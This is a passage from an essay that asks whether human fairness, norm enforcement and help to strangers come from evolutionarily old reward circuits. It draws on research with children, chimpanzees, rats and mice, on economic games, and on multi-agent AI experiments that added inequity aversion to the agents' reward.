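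It is surprising that children refuse the larger share. For a child offered four treats when another child gets one, accepting is worth 4 − 3b, where b measures how much she dislikes being ahead. This is below zero only if b is more than 4/3. Fehr and Schmidt thought even b = 1 very implausible, because such a person would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar. Refusing also takes away the other child's only treat, so kindness alone can't explain it. The children seem to react to something besides the size of the gap, perhaps to what accepting would imply about them.

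### What adults offer

Fehr and Schmidt collected results from ultimatum games in several countries. Of 875 offers, 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% gave less than a fifth. Raising the stakes made little difference. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum being divided was worth about three months' income, and 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

However, generous offers are poor evidence of a concern for fairness. The person with b = 0.3 would not give away a coin unprompted, since moving from 8 and 2 to 7 and 3 lowers the value to her from 6.2 to 5.8. Under the formula, she would do so only if b were above 0.5. But she would still offer about 31% to a responder she knew was like herself, because the responder would refuse anything less and leave her with nothing. Refusals are better evidence, because refusing costs the responder money and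 the game ends there, so she cannot be holding out for a better offer.

Competition can also hide a dislike of inequality. In experiments by Roth and colleagues in four countries, nine people made offers to a single responder, who could take only the highest. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting practically everything. Fehr and Schmidt show that their formula predicts this for any values of a and b. No single bidder can prevent an unequal result, so each does better by trying to win. Two societies could therefore behave very differently even if their members had the same motives.

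How equally adults share differs between societies. Blake and colleagues cite economic experiments in 15 small-scale societies (Henrich and colleagues, 2005) and later related work. People tend to offer more equal shares where they trade more with strangers. These differences show that much of what adults consider a decent offer depends on where they grew up. An innate liking for equal shares could still exist in all these societies, with experience determining how strongly people act on it.

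### Building envy and guilt from older parts

On the conserved-drive view, a sense of fairness might come from frustration, a learned ability to compare, and concern for approval. These are simpler than an innate idea of an equal share, which the view does not require.

Frustration is the easiest to explain, because ordinary value learning already includes it. If an animal expects a grape worth 3 and gets a cucumber worth 1, its prediction error is −2. This error is enough to explain most of the animal results. But the error is −2 whether the grape goes to a neighbour or an empty room, so frustration can't explain why people react more strongly when someone else benefits.

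Judging fairness also involves comparing one's own share with another person's. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* cites research in which infants as young as four months expected equal distributions, so the ability to notice an unequal share may develop early. But noticing inequality doesn't by itself make it unpleasant. Ritov and colleagues suggest that some species may lack the memory and reasoning to track who gets what, and the conserved-drive view depends on this kind of limit. However, they add that chimpanzees do seem able to compare alternative possibilities, so chimpanzees may lack the motivation instead.

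Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit could supply the motivation. Suppose a boy sees the child opposite as a rival (−0.5), with arousal of 0.6, and values a treat of his own at 0.1. If he gets one treat while the rival gets four and seems delighted (0.8), the rival's delight is worth 0.6 × −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.24 to him. His total is 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, so he does better by refusing. If each gets one treat and the rival seems mildly pleased (0.2), his total is 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04, so he accepts. The circuit can therefore produce the refusals that Blake and colleagues saw without any term for fairness.

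A problem arises when the other child is a friend. At +0.5, the friend's four treats bring the boy's total to 0.34, against 0.16 for an equal split, so he should be happy to get less. Consistent with this, bonobos in the token task objected less when their partner was one they often groomed, though this result was unstable. But Radovanović and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people disliked unfair offers from friends *more* than those from strangers. The product also changes smoothly as the other person's pleasure grows, with no peak at equal shares, where Fehr and Schmidt's formula has one.

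Concern for approval solves part of this problem. A friend who offers two coins out of ten seems to think little of the person receiving them, and that may hurt more than the missing coins. Concern for approval would also help explain why adults playing the ultimatum game refused unequal offers more often from a person than from a computer, a finding described in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013). But they also refused many of the computer's offers, even though no one else would have got the larger share. An insult can't explain those refusals, but frustration or a habit learned from dealing with people might.

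This construction also assumes that the spiteful half of the circuit is old, but there is little evidence for that. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could discard food that was out of their own reach. They did so equally often whether or not another chimpanzee was eating it. If chimpanzees don't mind others having more, a larger world model isn't enough to explain human envy. Retuning could help explain it by making a rival's pleasure matter more to humans than it does to chimpanzees.

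Frustration can't explain the dislike of getting more, because the child with four treats has nothing to be frustrated about. Compassion could lead him to hand some over, but in Blake's game he can only take the other child's treat away. The desire for approval explains it much better. If adults and peers look down on greedy children, a child who wants to be liked will avoid looking greedy, even if he loses four treats. Blake and colleagues suggest that children may refuse a larger share to protect their reputation as good partners. This fits the late age at which children begin to refuse larger shares, and the absence of this behavior in some societies.

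This explanation only works if other people already disapprove of taking more. Approval Reward can explain why a child adopts the local standard, but not why the society came to have it, which depends on how rules pass from one generation to the next. Some people also share when nobody will know. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say, and most people give between 10% and 50% even when the game is anonymous and played only once. They could be imagining someone judging them, but if the theory allows that, it can explain almost any sharing.

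Guilt over a larger share therefore seems the more distinctively human of the two reactions, but also the easier to explain without a special circuit for fairness. That explanation requires a concern for approval that chimpanzees lack or have only weakly. So whether the conserved-drive view can account for fairness depends largely on how well it explains why people care about their reputation.

### Writing fairness into the reward

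Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind tried the opposite approach and wrote fairness directly into the reward. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, they trained groups of five artificial agents in two games where each apple an agent collected earned it 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river, while the others can stay and eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents in both games could also fine one another. The agent imposing the fine lost 1 point and the agent fined lost 50.

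Agents trained only on apples and fines failed to cooperate well in either game. The researchers then added the Fehr–Schmidt terms to the reward. Because agents collect apples at different moments, the comparison used running totals in which older rewards count for less.

The two terms helped in different games. In Cleanup, agents that disliked being ahead did much better, and in each group two of them regularly cleaned the river. Disliking being behind did not help there, since fining an idle agent doesn't teach it to clean. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind was enough to improve the results, because it fined those that took too much, but the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

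Hughes and colleagues think the added terms worked mainly as an early warning. An agent that overharvests is rewarded at once and suffers only much later, and learning algorithms have difficulty connecting the later loss to the overharvesting. The terms penalised the agent immediately, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed this signal. An innate dislike of inequality might similarly help an animal that can't foresee distant consequences. But people are better at foresight than other animals, so this doesn't obviously explain why such a dislike would have evolved only in humans.

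Plain reward was enough for the agents that Jiang and colleagues trained, but neither agent could get water unless both did their part. In Cleanup, an agent can live off others' work, and ordinary reward learning didn't solve this problem. But that result comes from one learning algorithm in two small games, and the agents had no wish for approval and no elders to learn rules from, so their failure doesn't show that people need an innate fairness term. Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion could emerge if the agents' rewards evolved.

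The programmers also gave every agent in the experiment a direct reading of what each of the others had recently earned, so the fairness terms could compare exact numbers. Getting that information is the hardest part of the problem for a brain. On Byrnes's account, a child's steering subsystem gets at most a brief signal that the other child seems pleased.

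## Following and enforcing norms

A wish for approval can lead a child to share fairly in a place where people look down on greed. But that wish doesn't explain why people there look down on greed, or why she scolds another child for it. Norms, or social rules, also govern clothes, greetings, food, sex and how long to look someone in the eye.

Heyes distinguishes three sorts of normative behaviour. People comply when they do what their group approves of. They enforce when they react well to others who comply and badly to others who don't. They comment when they talk about what is allowed or required. Enforcement is especially hard to explain with evolutionarily old rewards, because the enforcer often gains nothing obvious.

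### An inherited system for rules

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich set out the standard nativist account in 2006. As Heyes describes it, their model has two innate parts. An acquisition mechanism detects signs of a norm in the child's surroundings and infers what the norm is. An execution mechanism stores the norm, detects violations, and produces the motivation to comply and to punish. These mechanisms are the same everywhere, but the local culture supplies the content, so one child learns to wear a hat while another learns not to. Supporters such as Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich think norms became so important to human life that genetic evolution favoured brains specialised for handling them.

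Supporters point out that every human society has norms, and that many of these affect status, food and choice of mate, which matter for reproduction. By the age of 3 to 5, children can tell what people should do from what they merely tend to do. People also obey norms when they have nothing to gain, for example by tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again. In anonymous games played only once, some people pay to punish players who contributed nothing.

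Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, describes a driver who loves speed but keeps to 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket, and who speeds once she knows there are no police. If she had internalised the norm, obeying it would be an end in itself and would depend much less on penalties. According to Kelly, people internalise a norm when their inherited norm system stores it.

Kelly considers where this system might get its motivating force. It could attach rules to existing emotions such as anger and disgust, and might also draw on desires and children's tendency to imitate. It could instead use plain good and bad feelings, from which some psychologists think people construct their emotions. Or it could have its own motivation, found nowhere else in the mind. Kelly takes this last possibility seriously but thinks nobody has made a convincing case for it yet.

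An inherited norm system would require a new primary reward only if it included a motivation unique to norms. Otherwise the motivation is old, and evolution added the machinery that connects it to rules. Someone can therefore believe in such a system and still think all the rewards behind it are conserved. Byrnes would object if the new machinery were in the cortex, since he thinks the cortex learns from scratch.

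### Norms as something people learn to think about

Heyes argues that the nativists' evidence doesn't show that the system is innate. Societies with similar problems could have arrived at norms independently. Reading is also important in many societies, but it is too recent for humans to have evolved machinery for it. Early development is evidence of innateness only if children haven't had enough information to learn from, and she thinks they have had plenty. Adults reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions, and Western parents bring up fairness while looking at picture books with their children. A person who punishes others despite ending up worse off may simply be generalising from cases where punishing brought a benefit.

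She also cites evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving reasons such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable if they also thought it was more common. This is some evidence against a system dedicated to what people *ought* to do, though a nativist could reply that copying the majority was usually a good way to do what one ought to.

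In Heyes's account, young children comply with norms and enforce them through processes that many animals share. For example, a Victorian child stands up when an adult enters the room and gets smiles and attention for it. After enough repetitions, the feeling of standing up in that setting becomes rewarding, and the child does it for its own sake. Later, mostly through conversation, children learn to think about what others expect of them and to interpret their vague unease as guilt or shame. Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", which children assemble from general abilities to reason and to understand other minds. She thinks cultural rather than genetic evolution has shaped it.

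Some of her evidence concerns differences in upbringing. At about age 3, children in China begin to favour people who have helped others, while children in Germany begin at about 5. Among people aged 5 to 86, those with more years of education score higher on tests of moral reasoning. These are correlations, and schooling might mainly improve how well people talk about moral dilemmas.

The Victorian child's pleasure in standing up, like the pleasure in the grandfather's doorbell, should fade if the rewards behind it stopped. Heyes adds that habit can keep the behaviour going, but habit doesn't explain why the child would be ashamed to stay seated. Her account works best if social rewards never stop completely.

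Critics of Heyes argue that such a useful ability would have become innate, because evolution would have favoured genes that reduced the learning it required. She answers with research on fear of snakes. Snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, but people seem to learn and unlearn fear of both in the same way. So evolution changed what people notice without giving them a special way of learning about it. Byrnes's brainstem detectors would have much the same effect.

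Heyes does accept that humans inherited some changes, including a greater capacity to learn and remember, a stronger tendency to attend to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards. The last of these matches the retuning view. So even the leading critic of an innate norm psychology doesn't claim that conserved rewards and a larger world model were enough.

### Children who correct a puppet

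Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether 2- and 3-year-olds would enforce an arbitrary rule. An experimenter taught each child a simple game. A puppet, operated by a second experimenter, then asked to join in and made a mistake. In the control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake. According to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, 3-year-olds protested against the mistakes in normative language, and 2-year-olds did so to some extent.

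The children had no stake in whether the puppet played correctly. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) point out that a child might obey a rule just to please adults, but that this doesn't obviously explain why she would correct someone else. Their experiment, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, indicates that children can treat an action as a rule even when adults don't present it as one.

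Heyes thinks such results count against a system for detecting local norms. In some later experiments, children saw one adult do something once and had no evidence that anyone else did it or approved of it. She suggests that the puppet's action was simply unfamiliar in that setting, and therefore slightly unpleasant. Children of this age have also learned that words like "No!" and "Stop!" change what other people do, and a watching adult may even smile at a child who uses them.

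In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) also question how much the method can reveal about early normative understanding. Heyes proposes testing this by making the "wrong" action as familiar as the right one, or by rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. The protests should then decline or reverse if she is right, but change little if the children are applying a rule.

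The control condition in the original experiment doesn't rule out her explanation, because an action can be familiar in one context and surprising in another. The children's age does little to rule it out either, because three-year-olds have already spent years among people who say "not like that" many times a day.

### Approval as a teacher

Cadenas (2023) argues in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* that approval and disapproval can pass on norms by acting as rewards and punishments, with no special adaptation for norms. Learning from other people's reactions is often safer or easier than learning from direct experience. A scolding for picking a poisonous mushroom only upsets a child, who may die if he eats it. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether his technique, the seed or the weather was at fault, but he can see a neighbour frown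 at his technique while he is still planting.

On this account, approval can also be a learned reward. A caregiver's good mood tends to come with food, warmth and gentle touch, and a bad mood with loud voices. The child learns this and eventually values the good mood for its own sake. This would make Byrnes's compassion circuit unnecessary. But a young chimpanzee also depends on its mother for food and comfort, so it should learn to value approval too, unless its mother's moods predict what happens next less reliably. Cannell's account of status-seeking has the same problem.

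Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that norms depend on any one mechanism. They start with what they call a normative regularity, a pattern of conformity that a community maintains by how its members respond. Queuing is a norm because people who push in get angry looks. Opening doors with the right hand is common but isn't a norm, since nobody minds if someone uses the left.

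People can learn such patterns through direct instruction, by working out what others expect, by copying the majority, or through simple reinforcement. For example, someone who gets jostled for standing still on an escalator where everyone else walks may come to prefer walking without ever thinking of a rule. Other norms, such as those about caring for infants, may build on inherited dispositions.

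If this is right, people have no single motive for following norms that could be classed as old or new. A norm about feeding babies could rely on a conserved drive, while a norm about hats relies on the desire for approval. This account is convincing for compliance, since people clearly obey different rules for different reasons. It is less helpful for explaining third-party punishment, in which someone punishes a wrong done to another person.

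### Punishing a wrong done to someone else

In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012) tested whether chimpanzees punish those who steal from others. Chimpanzees punished those who stole their own food but not those who stole from another chimpanzee, even when the victim was a close relative (National Geographic, *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged*). Riedl and colleagues suggest that third-party punishment may have evolved in the human lineage after it split from other apes.

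In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello found that captive chimpanzees retaliated against thieves but did not knock food out of another's reach just because they were worse off. The anger behind punishment could therefore be old, even if human ancestors later began to direct it at people who had not harmed them personally.

Chimpanzees sometimes intervene in others' conflicts. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) describes high-ranking animals that broke up fights, more often when the group was unstable. The researchers think this may reflect concern for the community. But such interventions were rare, and a high-ranking chimpanzee may want a calm group for its own reasons. A chimpanzee can also break up a fight without judging who broke a rule.

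Laboratory games may exaggerate how much humans differ from this, because the experimenter is always watching. In these games, adults, and children from about 6, will give up some of their own resources to punish someone who treated a third person unfairly. Some adults punish even when they believe the offender will never find out, so changing the offender's behaviour can't be their only aim. But in studies Heyes cites from more natural settings, Westerners rarely give up anything to punish on another's behalf when nobody is watching. In small-scale societies, people seldom make sacrifices to punish someone unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm.

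This evidence fits a wish for approval better than an innate urge to punish anyone who breaks a rule. However, most enforcement in daily life requires little sacrifice, such as frowning, gossiping or no longer inviting someone to dinner. Studies of costly punishment could therefore miss much of how people enforce norms, including when no one is watching.

### The start-up objection

Byrnes explains enforcement through Approval Reward. If a woman's friends admire honesty, she can show that she values it too by criticising a liar, and they will think better of her. One of his readers objected that this works only if people already see criticism of liars as a sign of honesty. If nobody has ever punished a liar, nobody will expect approval for it, so nobody will start doing it. The reader thought sympathy for victims might have led people to start punishing harmful acts, but people also punish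 harmless ones, such as wearing unfashionable clothes.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows the problem. Suppose confronting a liar costs 0.1 in unpleasantness, and full approval from onlookers is worth 0.5. If p is the share of onlookers who approve, and the others don't care, then

gain from punishing = 0.5p − 0.1

Punishing is worthwhile only if p is above 0.2. When p is 0.6, the gain is 0.2, so the practice can sustain itself. When p is 0, everyone who punishes loses 0.1 and learns not to do it again. Something other than approval has to raise p above 0.2 first.

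Byrnes replied with a two-step account. First, suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. When Beth argues for sushi, she makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth from "friend" towards "enemy" and Alice gets angry with her. Her anger requires no norm or wish for approval. Second, after seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that when one person is angry at another, the first probably dislikes what the second is doing.

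In the second step, people use this knowledge. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects this and finds it rewarding. In the calculation, p can be above zero before anyone has punished a liar for approval, because onlookers have already learned from ordinary quarrels that anger reveals what a person values. The same reasoning works for baggy jeans, so it also covers harmless violations.

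The reply answers the objection as the reader stated it, and the reader found it plausible. Chimpanzees retaliate against thieves, which suggests that anger over personal harm evolved early enough to support the first step. But Jensen and Riedl's chimpanzees reacted to theft, a narrower trigger than having one's evening made worse in any way. Byrnes also admits that he hasn't worked out how a quarrel changes the friend-or-enemy value.

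Doris might also not approve of what she sees. Anger can be unpleasant to watch, Ella may be her friend, and quarrels may have taught her to keep away from angry people. If half the onlookers disapproved as strongly as the others approved, Carol would gain nothing from their reactions on average and would end up worse off for enforcing the norm. So the reply shows how enforcement could start, but not that it usually would.

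Chimpanzees also see one another quarrel, but in the experiment they didn't punish on others' behalf. As with reputation, they may be unable to work out what an onlooker will think, or they may not care enough about it.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of early human cooperation suggests an easier way for enforcement to begin. He thinks human ancestors were cooperating by about 1.8 million years ago. When a group hunts together and shares the meat on the spot, someone who takes too much takes it from everyone present, and weapons let weaker members resist a bully. Everyone who punishes the taker is also a victim, so the first enforcement is ordinary retaliation. A child who grew up seeing the whole group get angry at the same act could easily learn that anger at greed is normal. We can't observe whether this happened, but it requires less of onlookers than Carol's attempt to impress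 Doris.

Artificial agents also needed a motive to start enforcing norms. In the Harvest game, the option of fining others did little good until Hughes and colleagues changed an agent's reward to penalize it for falling behind the others. This motive didn't depend on approval, much as Byrnes's first step requires.

### Culture as training data

*Does History Have an End*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares life under social norms to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a language model's answers and developers use those judgements to train the model towards the ones people prefer. A child similarly gets feedback from parents, friends and strangers, who got theirs from an earlier generation. This is only an analogy, but it highlights how much of a child's reward depends on other people's reactions, and so on what those people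 have learned to approve of.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends and idols admire walkers and find readers embarrassing, she will probably come to think of walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit she struggles to resist. She would think the reverse if they admired readers and found walkers embarrassing.

The learning equation gives the same result. If reactions to walking average +0.6 and reactions to reading average −0.6, the part of each activity's value that comes from approval settles near those figures. Swapping the reactions swaps these values, even though the drives, the cortex and the learning rate stay the same. Byrnes thinks these differences affect what people use their willpower for and how they would change themselves if they could.

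Societies differ in how they treat norms. Heyes cites research that classes India and Japan as "tight" cultures, with many strict norms and little tolerance of deviance, and the Netherlands and Ukraine as "loose" ones. Upbringing may even affect how people understand other minds. In a standard test, a child must predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. American children typically pass at 4 or 5, but 38% of 12- to 14-year-olds on Nguna, an island in Vanuatu, failed. The test may suit American children better, or children on Nguna may rely more on rules about behaviour than on guesses about beliefs.

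Humans and chimpanzees therefore differ in what earlier generations have left them to learn from, as well as in their brains. This makes the conserved-drive view easier to defend, because old rewards don't have to produce a concern for honesty from nothing within one lifetime. Each generation can start with what the previous one approved of. But it also makes the view harder to test, because everyone researchers can study has had years of this training. Nobody can observe which motives human drives and a human cortex would produce without it.

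Culture alone also can't explain why approval matters to people. If children didn't care about frowns, frowning at them would teach them very little. They also care more about some people's frowns than others'. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds tend to copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, although the 40-year-olds usually provide their food and shelter. In his model, the arousal and friend-or-enemy values determine whose reactions matter to a child, so innate settings still influence which parts of a culture the child takes in.

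## Helping distant strangers

Children learn what to value from the reactions of people around them, but many adults also give money to refugees or famine victims whose reactions they will never see. This is the strongest case for the conserved-drive view. Until recently, nobody could learn about a famine on another continent or send anything to relieve it, so natural selection can't have produced an innate circuit specifically for helping distant strangers. The motive must come from circuits that evolved for something else, together with a world model that can represent people far away.

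But the argument doesn't settle how old those circuits are. If human ancestors evolved a new or retuned circuit for sympathy with members of their own band, it could also have responded when their descendants read about distant famines. Selection may also have favoured people whose neighbours saw them being generous, and a donation to a foreign hospital can still impress neighbours. The conserved-drive view therefore needs evidence that other mammals have a suitable drive and that learning is enough to direct it at strangers.

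### From pups to adults in distress

Psychologist Stephanie Preston traces human altruism to parental care. According to *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, her theory starts from the circuits that make rats, mice and monkeys retrieve their helpless young. Animals that avoid newborns begin to approach them after giving birth or spending time around them, and may then protect young that aren't their own. Preston thinks the same system leads people to run into burning buildings to save strangers.

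Such a loose trigger would usually have worked well enough. *Psychopathy to Altruism* raises the possibility that animals favour kin because they spend a lot of time near them, rather than because they can detect relatedness. An animal that cares for whatever is small, helpless and familiar will mostly care for its own family, unless something else comes to seem familiar too.

In 2026, Weizhe Hong's laboratory found direct evidence for part of this idea. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* reports that mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, mainly by grooming them. Both behaviours engaged neurons in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus already associated with parenting. When the team silenced the neurons that had been active during parenting, the mice groomed stressed adults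 less. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers* adds that silencing the neurons active during comforting also reduced pup grooming. The two groups of neurons overlapped only partly, but both behaviours depended on a pathway from this area to the brain's dopamine system.

This is better evidence than the earlier experiments on helpful rats that responding to another's distress is rewarding for evolutionarily old reasons. The brain area is also roughly where Byrnes expected to find his "thinking of a conspecific" flag. But the smell or sound of a stressed mouse could be enough to trigger the behaviour, without the responding mouse detecting what the other feels.

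*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second route to helping. The researchers injected a painful component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the injured spot, but did less of both if the researchers had added a local anaesthetic. Mice that could only watch through a clear divider had higher levels of stress hormone than those that could touch the injured mouse. A drug that blocks part of the stress response also reduced grooming and licking.

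Comforting depended on vasopressin from the hypothalamus acting on V1a receptors in the amygdala. Lim and colleagues added the same receptor to meadow voles, but in a different brain region. Mice without oxytocin groomed normally, although *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* describes the hormone as important in mammalian parental care. Similarly, prairie voles could bond without the oxytocin receptor.

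A mouse that comforts its cagemate because it is stressed itself may only want its own stress to end. The 17th-century writer La Rochefoucauld thought all human love was similarly self-interested. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), psychologist Dan Batson defends the opposite view, that concern for someone in need leads people to want that person's welfare as an end in itself. Byrnes's account is compatible with Batson's because the helper learns to want the other person to feel better.

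Preston's theory also predicts that people will most readily help someone helpless who immediately needs something the helper can provide. Vickers, Seidler and colleagues (2023), in *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, tested this with 29 people in a brain scanner and 117 students at keyboards. Participants read about charities and decided how much of the money they had just earned to donate. The researchers varied whether the charities helped babies or children or helped adults, and what kind of aid they gave. In a story about a capsized boat, for example, a charity might pull people from the water, warm them up afterwards, or buy harnesses or blankets in advance. Participants gave the most to charities that offered immediate, nurturing care to the very young.

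The result fits the theory, but students also grow up hearing that babies come first, so they may have learned the preference. The theory is also weaker at explaining help that is neither urgent nor parental. It is better at explaining why a photograph of a starving infant moves people than why someone pays for a well that a village will use for thirty years.

### Which rats a rat will free

*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) provides the clearest evidence that learning can direct helping at strangers. The researchers placed a male rat of the white Sprague-Dawley strain in an arena with another male trapped in a clear tube, whose door only the free rat could open. Each free rat had one hour-long session a day for twelve days (thirteen for fostered rats), and the researchers counted how many learned to open the door.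 The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawley or Long-Evans, a black-and-white strain.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with the trapped rat | Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with a different Sprague-Dawley | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with the trapped rat | Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had never lived with a Long-Evans | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
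| Had lived with one Long-Evans for two weeks | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Raised among Long-Evans from birth | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Raised among Long-Evans from birth | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 1 of 8 |

Two weeks with a single Long-Evans rat was enough to make most rats of another strain help Long-Evans strangers. Rats raised among Long-Evans rats also helped Long-Evans strangers but mostly ignored rats of their own strain, so they evidently had no innate preference for their own strain. However, the groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others. The study also had no comparison group fostered within its own strain, so it couldn't determine whether fostering itself made the rats less helpful.

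The rats' motive is also uncertain. The freed rat stayed in the arena for the rest of the hour, so the rat that opened the door gained company. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (*Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, 2021) gave rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat. The rats worked for both, but did not show the altruistic sharing that earlier research had reported. If rats open the door for company, the Chicago results show which strains they like to be near, but not necessarily whose distress bothers them.

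Tests with food have a similar problem. Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015), in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, let rats choose between a compartment where only they got food and one where a partner next door also got some. The rats chose to feed both more often than expected by chance. They gave up nothing by doing so, and *Exploring rodent prosociality* notes that this choice also let them eat in the company of another rat.

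Some rodents help others without prior experience of their strain. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, mice groomed stressed mice more than calm ones, whether or not the mice knew each other. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* found an effect of strain or familiarity in only four of seven studies. It also cites evidence that adolescent rats share as much with rats from other groups as with their own, but adults do not. At least some rodents may therefore start out willing to help fairly broadly and later become more selective.

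Chimpanzees help others achieve practical goals, but they are less inclined than people to share resources, and they don't inform others of things that would help them. Helping a stranger is therefore not uniquely human, at least when the stranger is present and helping takes little effort. Only humans make real sacrifices for someone they know just from a description, or for thousands of such people at once.

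### How much a stranger's suffering counts

In simplified form, the reward from Byrnes's circuit is arousal × friend-or-enemy value × perceived pleasure. If a friend with a value of +0.5 is clearly suffering (−0.8) and arousal is at its maximum of 1, the reward is −0.4. Knowing about the suffering is unpleasant, which gives a reason to relieve it. If the sufferer is a stranger with a value of 0, the reward is 0, however badly he suffers and however well one understands his suffering. A larger world model can't change this unless it also changes the stranger's value.

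How much a person cares about strangers therefore depends on the value strangers start with and on what the person learns to associate with them. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that people will probably feel like friends to us if they resemble people who have made our lives better. This fits the rats' behavior well, since a pleasant Long-Evans cagemate could make other Long-Evans rats seem like friends too.

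Resemblance can be much more abstract for a human. A woman who sees a photograph of a refugee carrying his daughter may be reminded of her own father, even if the two men look nothing alike. If the refugee's value rises to 0.3 and the photograph produces arousal of 0.5, his distress is worth −0.12 to her. Learning can thus extend a conserved circuit's response to people on another continent.

But a small difference in the starting value could matter as much as all this learning. Suppose a stranger's suffering produces arousal of 0.3. A small donation would end the suffering but feel like a loss of 0.02. If strangers start at 0.05, relieving the suffering is worth 0.012 and she keeps her money. If they start at 0.1, it is worth 0.024 and she gives. If human ancestors had evolved the higher value, many more acts of kindness would have become worthwhile, as the retuning view would predict.

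*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes instead that the starting value is already positive. People constantly simulate one another in order to cooperate, as when two people carry a table and each takes the nearer end without discussion. The hypothesis is that humans have an extra component that makes it rewarding when the simulated person gets what they want. This component would operate weakly even towards a stranger, as when someone holds a door open in a city they will never visit again. Fear, envy or hatred can suppress it.

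This account explains why people sometimes want others to have things they don't care for themselves. It is less clear how an innate component could recognise that a preference has been satisfied, because the steering subsystem has no signal for wanting vanilla ice cream or a rare doll.

People who give a kidney to a stranger are a hard test for either account. Suppose the operation and recovery feel like a loss of 0.3. If a donor values the stranger at 0.1 and her arousal is 0.3, relieving the stranger's suffering is worth 0.024, far less than the loss. If she values the stranger at 0.5 and her arousal is 0.8, it is worth 0.32, slightly more than the loss. She may also feel the reward again each time she thinks about the recipient, so a weaker reaction could add up over the months before surgery.

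The formula suggests a way to test what sets donors apart. If they generally have higher arousal, they should also react more strongly to their friends' feelings and to approval, because the arousal term multiplies both. If they assign strangers a higher initial value, they should distinguish less between strangers and friends. Either result would show that a circuit's settings can vary between people of similar intelligence. The difference needn't be innate, since experience could also cause it. Some donors, for example, may have watched a relative go through years of dialysis.

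Societies also differ in how they treat strangers, and experience is the more obvious explanation for that. If people regularly gain from trading with strangers, they should come to value them more, which could be why people offer more equal shares where they trade more with strangers. They may instead have learned a norm of fair dealing without feeling any warmer towards strangers. Byrnes describes another way people come to care about others in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where someone who thinks of bees as automatons begins to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends and idols do.

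### One victim and many

Someone who weeps over a single trapped child may feel almost nothing when they read that an earthquake has killed ten thousand people. Psychologists call the stronger response to a particular, known person the identified-victim effect. A circuit that responds to one person's apparent feelings at a time would be expected to produce this effect. The product has no term for the number of victims. If a photograph of the child produces arousal of 0.5, the statistic produces only 0.05, and the other two terms are equal, the child's distress counts ten times as much as the earthquake victims' distress.

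A reader of *Social drives 1* questioned why stage fright grows with the size of the audience when compassion may not grow with the number of victims. Byrnes replied that a performer can look from one real face to another, and each face triggers the innate detectors. A news report about an earthquake is several steps removed from anything those detectors respond to. His answer implies that seeing a crowd of victims should affect people more than reading how many there are, and that a performer should feel calmer if the audience wears masks.

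A new or retuned circuit could produce the same effect. There are also simpler explanations. For example, a donor can solve one child's problem completely but can't do the same for ten thousand people. Still, the effect makes it unlikely that people help strangers mainly out of a general wish to reduce suffering, since that wish should be stronger when more people are suffering.

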